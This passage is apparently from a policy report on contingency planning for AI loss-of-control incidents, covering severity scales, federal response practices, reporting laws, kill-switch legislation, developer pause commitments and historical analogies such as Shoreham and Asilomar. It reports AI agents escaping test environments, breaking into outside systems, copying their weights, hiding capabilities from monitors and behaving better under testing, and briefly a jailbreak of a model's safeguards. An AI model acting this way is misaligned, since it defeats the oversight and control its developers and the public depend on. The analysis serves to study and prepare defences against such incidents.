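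| 3 | An agent enters a system that belongs to somebody else | A named executive | Pause all testing of the model and telephone the system's owner |
| 4 | A copy of the model is running where the company can't switch it off | The chief executive and a government official | Ask other companies and network operators to find the copy and cut it off |

The levels depend on how much control the company has lost and very little on how much damage the agent has done. An escaped copy might do less harm on its first day than a false visa application, so a scale based on damage would wrongly rank the escape as less serious.

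### The trigger and the person who decides

Each observation in that scale can serve as a trigger because somebody can check it within minutes. The official definition of a control incident would be a much poorer trigger because it depends on whether an attacker instructed the agent, which investigators may need days to find out. The plan should take effect based on what people can see, and they can classify the event afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA allow for this, since they want companies to be able to stop an agent as soon as they detect even a near-miss.

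It is harder to decide when an incident stops being one company's problem. Most importantly, RAND found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate a risk. Since then the agencies have supplied a definition, which RAND had also asked for, and have told companies to prepare criteria and run drills. They haven't set the threshold, and can hardly do so until they have a common severity scale.

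Nobody has agreed, with good reason, on when an escape should count as an emergency. Many researchers at the AI companies told reporters that hundreds or thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. If every escape counted, officials would have declared several emergencies a day and soon stopped paying attention. If they waited until a model had spread around the world, they would be left with the last-resort measures that Vermeer found unpromising.

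The fourth level of the invented scale lies between these extremes. It excludes a stray visa application but can apply while there is still only one copy to find. It works only for models whose weights the developer keeps private, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and thousands of copies may already be running where the developer can't switch them off. RAND noted that this also makes open-weight models hard to monitor. A threshold for these models would have to depend on what a copy does, such as acquiring computers that nobody gave it.

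The plan should name the person who decides whether to pause or restart a project, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in these decisions, and to be briefed on the risks before they decide. Executives have the authority to stop an expensive project, but they also answer for its deadlines, and briefing them takes time. A company can avoid that delay by letting the engineer on duty stop anything and requiring an executive only for the restart.

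On the government's side, the Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Judging how dangerous an incident is would be a separate job and would need technical staff. The obvious candidates work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the part of NIST that helped to write the practices. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that officials at this supposedly independent centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. People might therefore reasonably doubt a finding that there was no emergency if declaring one would have been politically awkward.

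### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Stopping an agent should disrupt little if the company has prepared for it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers that a company sets up for one test and then deletes. If the company stops such a test by mistake, it loses a few hours of work. The agencies also want the response policy enforced automatically. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic responses only for accidents, but in a test environment the agencies' choice seems right, since a false alarm does so little harm. Automatically shutting down an agent that helps to run a hospital would be much more dangerous.

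The preparation has to cover other places an agent could run. The agencies tell companies to identify and restrict the ways an agent could keep running after they try to stop it, and to watch especially for channels it could use to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Otherwise responders might delete the copy they know about and leave another running. RAND warned that ordinary security measures such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

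Deleting a single-use computer also deletes the evidence on it that investigators need, so the logs have to be sent during the test to a separate place that the agent can't alter. According to Hoefer, the agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report.

The list of practices puts collecting evidence before shutting the activity down. A security team may be tempted to watch an agent before stopping it, as police sometimes watch a burglar to find accomplices. If the agent can copy itself, every hour of watching may double the work of removing it. Companies don't have to follow the practices in the order listed, since the agencies say to apply them throughout an incident. A company that has sent its logs elsewhere can stop the agent immediately and study it later.

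### When the agents may start again

The seventh practice requires a company to verify and strengthen its containment before the agents resume. Without this requirement, a company under pressure may just delete the faulty test and soon start another. Verification should include a search for copies, for the reason Gruetzemacher gives about dormant ones. Someone other than the team that built the containment should probably do the verification.

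NIST, NSA and CISA suggest partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established firms that respond to cyberattacks. An established firm would have traced many break-ins. It might be less able to judge whether the model would attempt another, which is closer to what the smaller organisations study. Both kinds of organisation could help investigate a serious incident.

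### Whom to tell, and how soon

On 9 October 2026 the US government's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). But a week later, three federal agencies included notification among their voluntary practices.

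Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formally reporting a qualifying incident to a government body from continuously sharing safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Near-misses are most useful for sharing safety knowledge. Hoefer argues that, unlike an accident, which shows what failed once, a collection of near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing. The agencies have set up channels for both reporting and sharing.

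A candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. It could help engineers elsewhere prevent another incident, but companies have a reason to withhold it because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it against them. The government may have begun to address this. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, the task force advised federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for twelve months so that companies would report critical incidents voluntarily. Even if the news item is accurate, limiting regulatory liability wouldn't stop private victims from suing.

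Several laws set firmer deadlines:

- California's SB 53, whose duties began in January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 with a start date of January 2027, allows 72 hours.
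- The European Union's AI Act has since August 2025 required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice translates this into deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

These laws may miss the kind of incident that the federal practices describe. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify. A narrow definition spares regulators many trivial reports, but it also means they learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone or shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

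A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't address slow detection. Anthropic did not detect the Philadelphia tip until late September, so a 72-hour rule would have shortened the 81-day delay by perhaps a week or two, and only better monitoring could have prevented the rest.

The victims of an incident need a plan too. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed. This is partly true, because nearly all the practices concern what developers should do in their own systems. The agencies do ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This would help a business that notices something odd in its own records, but it would do less for one that doesn't know an agent has been in its systems and has to decide, on the day it finds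 out, whether to disconnect its computers.

### Drills

A drill can show whether the other parts of a plan work together. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Some of the most useful things to test are mundane, such as contact details. When OpenAI finally told Australia about the Medicare break-in, it emailed an inbox for public tips. A half-hour exercise would have shown that OpenAI had no better address.

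CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes an earlier series of exercises in which US government officials and companies talked through cyber incidents involving AI systems. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together. Mistakes found this way are easy to fix because no one depends on the draft yet.

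The companies also hold private exercises about the day after an AI disaster. Axios reported in October 2026 that these concentrate on the political backlash. A company needs to know what it will tell Congress, but rehearsing the hearings doesn't test whether anyone can find an escaped model. The exercises probably also involve lobbyists and press officers rather than the engineers who would have to stop the model.

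### Plans for a whole country

The practices are meant for one company and its tests, but a national plan has to cover incidents that involve many companies, or a model whose developer has lost control of it. The White House called for such a plan in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, asking the government to add AI incident response to existing doctrine and best practice so that a failure would do as little damage as possible to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

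There has been slow progress since then. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and the practices came out in October. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the remaining work. NIST intends to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, which security teams already use, and to work on evidence collection and information sharing. It also has to clarify the responsibilities of the companies that develop a model, the businesses that deploy it and the people who use it.

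Industry has tried to fill some of these gaps itself. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response*, a framework published in March 2026, includes a section on how responsibilities differ between providers and consumers of AI. It is sensible to settle these responsibilities by contract, but a contract binds only the parties who sign it, and an AI agent can get into the systems of a business that has never dealt with the agent's developer.

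Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026, which combines response with resilience, covers much more than one company's tests. The federal practices are much easier to adopt, because a company can put most of them in place right away without anyone's permission. Gruetzemacher's measures would matter more if an AI had already spread, but governments must fund them years ahead.

China includes AI in its general emergency planning. Its revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names AI among the risks officials must prepare for. The country's emergency law divides the work into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials grade emergencies on a four-level scale, and the grade determines which level of government takes charge.

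This gives China an official link between how severe an incident is and who decides the response, which the American practices leave each company to work out. The existing system also has staff, budgets and telephone numbers. But its scale was designed for floods and factory explosions. Officials can grade a flood by counting deaths and damaged houses, but they can't use that method for a model that has just copied itself to a foreign server, because it hasn't hurt anyone. They would need AI-specific criteria to grade it correctly. If a local official classed it as minor, the decision would stay at the level least able to deal with it.

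### One incident from first alert to restart

Suppose an AI company is testing whether an agent can break into a practice network. Late on a Friday evening, the practice network stops responding. The agent looks for another way to finish the task, finds a mistake in the settings that separate the test from the internet, and enters a furniture maker's real server. The AI company follows the federal practices as well as it can.

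| Time | What happens | Does current guidance settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 23:52 | A monitor reports a connection to an unknown address | Yes, if the company has listed this as an indicator |
| 23:53 | An automatic control stops the agent and the company saves the logs | The stop, yes. Undecided: common standards for what evidence to keep |
| 00:20 | The engineer on duty asks whether this is a control incident | Partly. Undecided: how large an action must be to count as "significant" |
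| 00:30 | The engineer gives it a severity level | Undecided: there is no common scale |
| 00:45 | An executive pauses other tests of the model | Yes, if the company's own policy covers the case |
| 01:30 | The company looks for copies and asks whether this is a national emergency | The search, yes. Undecided: the threshold for an emergency |
| 02:00 | The company tries to reach the furniture maker | Yes in principle. Undecided: who makes the call if a contractor ran the test |
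| 08:00 | The company notifies the government | It should do so immediately. Undecided: the penalty for not doing so |
| Day 6 | Engineers establish the cause | Yes, the company should analyse the root cause |
| Day 10 | Executives approve a restart | Undecided: whether anyone outside the company must agree |
| Week 6 | The company publishes an account | Yes in principle. Undecided: how to protect a candid report from use in court |

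The first minutes go well because the company has made the decisions beforehand. The trouble starts when it needs help from outside, because nobody answers the telephone at the furniture factory at two in the morning. The company has a record of the agent's commands, but only the furniture maker can examine the server and see what changed. The company's staff can't log in to check, since that would be a second unauthorised entry after the agent's.

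Customers may also be using the same model. If the agent reached the server through a mistake in the test's settings, they are probably safe. If the more important cause is the model's tendency to look for a way around any obstacle, it could do the same in a customer's office. The company has to decide on Saturday morning, before it knows the cause, whether to warn them. A warning would cause the company some embarrassment if the settings turned out to be the whole explanation, but staying silent could do other people much more harm if they weren't.

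By Monday an engineer has corrected the settings, and the project's manager wants to start again. The containment is now stronger, so a narrow reading of the seventh practice would allow a restart, but the model is just as prone to look for another way out as it was on Friday. It would be better to first make the practice network fail on purpose, inside a sealed copy of the test, and restart only if the agent stops and reports the fault.

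## When does a contingency plan restrict research after all?

Contingency plans can restrict research in several ways. A government may forbid an activity until the operator has an approved plan for its failure, the planned response may be to stop the activity, or developers may agree beforehand to stop if a trigger occurs. A rule that somebody must approve agents' containment before the agents can restart limits research, even though nobody has banned anything. Anyone who prefers planning because it leaves research alone should therefore check what the plan requires.

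### A finished reactor without an evacuation plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished its Shoreham nuclear power station in 1984, after more than ten years of construction. The station never operated commercially, mainly because of an emergency planning rule.

The rule followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the authorities had to improvise. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the reactor to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. The next year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, made emergency planning a condition of running one at full power. Before a reactor could do so, the NRC had to find "reasonable assurance" that people could and would take adequate protective measures in an emergency. The plans had to cover evacuation or shelter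 within about ten miles of a reactor, and contaminated food and water within about 50 miles.

A power company can't carry out such a plan alone, because the police close roads and local officials run the schools and buses. The rule therefore gave states and counties a way to stop a reactor by declining to plan for it. The commission acknowledged at the time that inaction by local governments might keep some reactors from operating.

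In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely. Long Island is narrow, and many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to get away. If far more people fled than the authorities had advised to leave, as happened in Pennsylvania, they would block the roads for those in most danger. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to approve any plan sponsored by LILCO.

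LILCO responded with a plan in which its own employees would direct the traffic, but a state court ruled in 1985 that the company had no authority to do police work. The NRC, however, allowed tests at up to 5% of full power. In 1987 it changed its rule so that it could assume that officials who refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency, and would generally follow the company's plan. In February 1989 LILCO agreed to hand the plant over to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity prices, two months before the NRC granted a full-power licence. The plant had cost more than $5 billion, and customers paid for most of it. The tests added to the expense because they made the reactor radioactive and so harder to dismantle.

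A refusal to plan did not always close a reactor. Massachusetts refused to plan for six of its towns that lay within ten miles of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, but New Hampshire took part, and the NRC licensed the plant in 1990 under the same changed rule. At Shoreham, both the county and the state refused, and the state also had a say in what LILCO could charge.

People still disagree about whether Suffolk County was protecting its residents or using a safety rule to get rid of a reactor it didn't want. It is hard to tell because the county's refusal to take part made the evacuation plan much worse. Without the police, an evacuation might well fail on roads that would have been adequate with their help. The NRC was probably right to assume that officials would help in a real emergency, but without rehearsal they would have had to improvise, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

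A law requiring AI companies to have an approved emergency plan could create the same difficulty. If the plan depended on hospitals, network operators or state agencies, any of them could hold up a model by refusing to take part. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what happens if one refuses. They could also require approval before a company pays to train the model. LILCO started building its nuclear plant in 1973, seven years before the emergency-planning rule existed, so the dispute came after it had spent most of the money.

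### When the response is to stop

Most contingency plans for AI include some way of switching a model off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would legally require the largest companies to have one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

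The bill applies to a company that offers a model to others if the computing used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut it down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

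The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order the company to take any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Outside structured testing, four kinds of event would count:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
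- Conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

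Some of these triggers are much easier to check than others. Officials can count deaths, but by the time ten people have died, it may be too late to respond. They could act on a loss-of-control scenario before anyone was hurt, but they would have to decide what goal a model was pursuing, which even its developers may not know. Read literally, the loss-of-control trigger might cover a customer's agent that ignores a minor instruction in order to finish a task. The only protection against an absurd shutdown is the requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident.

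A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The measures listed in the bill concern running a model and giving people access to it. None stops a company from training another model, so the bill restricts research far less than the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development. But AI researchers use the models as tools, and the people investigating an incident may need to run the model that caused it. A complete shutdown would interrupt both kinds of work, although the company would have to preserve the weights and the records.

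The requirement to have a switch could also become a condition of operating, like the evacuation plan at Shoreham. A strict rule would in effect forbid covered companies from publishing weights, since they couldn't switch off downloaded copies. The bill leaves this open, but CISA would have to consider how companies make their weights available when it updates the definitions of which companies and models the law covers.

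### The dispute over the switch

The bill's supporters deny that it would slow AI down. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies that can reliably stop their agents to release them sooner and win customers in riskier lines of business. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. The release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

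Steinhauser's argument is stronger than Beall's. If a good off switch could win customers, companies would have a reason to build one without a law, so Beall's argument supports having switches more than it supports requiring them by law. A law is useful mainly where a company would save money by neglecting the switch, or would hesitate to use it while its rivals kept operating.

The US government can already stop a model, as it showed in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, so that people could use the model to find security weaknesses and learn how to exploit them. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality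 in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein used this episode to argue that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument, which is probably the best case for the Lieu–Moran bill. The bill at least names the official in charge, lists the triggers and lets a company appeal. Without such a law, officials will use whatever statute is available, as they did here, when an export rule turned an order about foreigners into a worldwide shutdown.

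The press release presents the bill as an answer to the June shutdown and to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill fits neither event well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one of the excluded kinds of testing, as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's network is no longer in one. The June shutdown fits even less well, because people had found a way to misuse the model, and misuse by a customer isn't one of the bill's four kinds of incident.

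In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that kill-switch proposals leave three things "dangerously unclear": who can use the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill is reasonably clear about who can use it. The bill is looser about what can be shut off, since a proportionate action could be anything from suspending one account to shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Officials writing the technical requirements would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty. The bill's four triggers partly define when a shutdown is justified, but the broadest leaves a great deal to the secretary's judgement.

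The bill also doesn't state when an order ends. A company that repaired the fault after three months would have missed both appeal deadlines, and the bill sets no test the company could pass to have the order lifted. Congress could easily add one, such as an independent check that the shutdown mechanism works and that the fault no longer occurs.

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its prospects may improve afterward, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will join its leadership.

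### If-then commitments

A government that decides during an emergency whether to stop a model will be short of time and information. Developers could instead decide years earlier what would make them stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or development if those protections aren't ready.

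Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Before releasing it, the developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that guidance. An if-then commitment is a conditional restriction, and much of its appeal is political. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous next year and someone who thinks it never will can both sign, because the second person expects the promise to restrict almost nothing.

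The promise works only if the developer tests often enough, because a model that was harmless at the last test might pass the threshold before the next one. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, therefore required tests whenever the effective computing power used in training had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also set the warning threshold some way below the dangerous one, which in effect gave the company more time to respond. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made a broader promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

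Anthropic has since moved away from the strictest form of the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) replaced it in February, saying that two years of experience had revealed shortcomings as well as benefits. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and published risk reports with external review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

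The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The blogger still prefers an open withdrawal to a promise that the company quietly breaks later or rewrites just before releasing a model. That is fair, but it also exposes the weakness of voluntary commitments, which require nothing of a company while the trigger is remote and are most tempting to revise when it is close.

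The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework still has an explicit stop. A model with "high" capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity, needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "critical" level it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. When Astra reached the critical level in September 2026, the measure OpenAI announced was a limit on access to the model.

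Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework focuses on the use of models rather than their training. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its own governance bodies must approve this case before the model is released and, for some capabilities, also before large-scale use inside the company. According to the framework, such protections will do society much good only if other developers adopt similar ones.

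So the if-then idea remains, but mostly as a rule about release, and the company that wants to release the model usually judges whether the condition has been met. Competition explains much of this, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. A law that applied the same condition to every developer would remove that excuse within one country, but not between countries.

### A delay without a trigger

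Late in 2026 Anthropic restricted its own research in another way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets, including Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

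Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first. Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting, and argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. Developers would not have known what to do with the time, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that needed study. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

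This favors conditional restriction over early restriction, since it implies that a delay is most useful once the technology is capable enough to study. The Collingridge dilemma counts against waiting. By 2026 the companies had investors, customers and foreign rivals that made slowing down much harder than it would have been in 2023.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, impose a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pace the most advanced models. Pacing would be an if-then commitment with the force of law. It would include "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*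 (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wants to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

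Anthropic changed its training schedule in the November delay because it wanted a higher standard than it had at the time. No incident or published threshold prompted the change. The September essay was a reaction to an incident, but it did not change the training schedule. By the definitions used for the other measures, the November delay is a preventive restriction that a company imposed on itself.

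The company also decides how the delay ends. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Outsiders can't tell what would satisfy Anthropic. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could answer the question more reliably if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

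A clearer test may be coming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date, around the time the delay could end.

### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay stops one training run while the company's research continues, so the company soon makes up most of the lost time.

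A waiting period sounds like a smaller measure but would do more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental one in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait applies to each such model, so its effects can add up, and it slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

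| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and the ranges around them are wide. The second row also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. If small improvements were exempt, a company might avoid the wait by releasing many models that are each only slightly better than the last.

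Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so it can't get those years by slowing down on its own. An immediate pause would provide some time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal to slow down together. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

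Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are great. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two sides differ mainly over how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of extra work is enough, a modest slowdown fits within the American lead. If it takes ten years, the slowdown has to include China, and the two sides disagree about whether stopping first makes an agreement more likely. A unilateral pause might persuade China that the United States is sincere, or it might give China time to catch up and less reason to sign.

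Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what should trigger a limit. Amodei would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because the science of risk assessment is too immature to determine whether a model is safe enough. Inspectors can measure computing power more objectively than safety, but it is a crude measure of danger, and a more efficient method could produce the same dangerous model within the cap.

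### A restriction that ended

The biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 had recently learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria.

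The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

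The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks, and required weakened bacteria for many experiments. One approved strain needed nutrients it could not get in the gut. The Foresight Institute later proposed a similar dependence, on a "vitamin", for self-copying machines. The guidelines still prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

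An NIH team then tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus did, and in most cases did not infect them at all. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was so poorly adapted to the gut that nobody was likely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

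The evidence that ended the restriction came from the same kind of experiment that had caused the alarm. A total ban would have prevented that experiment and might have left the biologists as uncertain as they were in 1974. A restriction meant to end when people know more has to allow the research they would learn from, usually under a strong safeguard such as a sealed laboratory. Likewise, if a pause on AI also stopped safety researchers from studying the most capable models, nobody would learn whether it was safe to resume.

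Some people objected to letting biologists judge their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides and then recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions. The council agreed in early 1977. The historian Susan Wright later argued that scientists who wanted to work freely and keep up with foreign competitors had shaped how the safety evidence was gathered and presented. Even so, the techniques that the guidelines covered have caused no known epidemic in the decades of experiments since then.

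AI is harder to clear in this way, because a model, unlike a bacterium, may behave better when it is being tested.

### What makes a trigger credible

People will trust a conditional restriction if they can see when it applies, someone other than the restricted party can check, and they know how it ends. The measures described here differ widely on all three.

| Measure | What sets it off | Who checks | What ends it |
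|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation-plan rule | A request for a full-power licence | The NRC | Approval of a plan |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security, then a court | The bill sets no test |
| Anthropic's training delay | The company's wish for a higher standard | The company | The company's satisfaction |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model that advances the frontier | The company | 14 days |
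| DNA moratorium of 1974 | The scientists' letter | Other scientists, then the NIH | Better evidence or containment |

A good trigger can be simple. Fortune (2026) reported that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the model pauses automatically. It is easy to tell when the time limit has passed, and nobody has to persuade an executive to interrupt an expensive project. However, a tired engineer could mark an alert as resolved without investigating it. An outside evaluator who reviewed a sample of closed alerts would soon notice if that became a habit.

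Outside checks also reduce false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It stops 90 dangerous models and 190 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the stops are mistakes. If a second team tests the 280 stopped models with an equally accurate test that makes independent errors, it clears 171 harmless models but also 9 dangerous ones. The restriction then applies to 81 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones.

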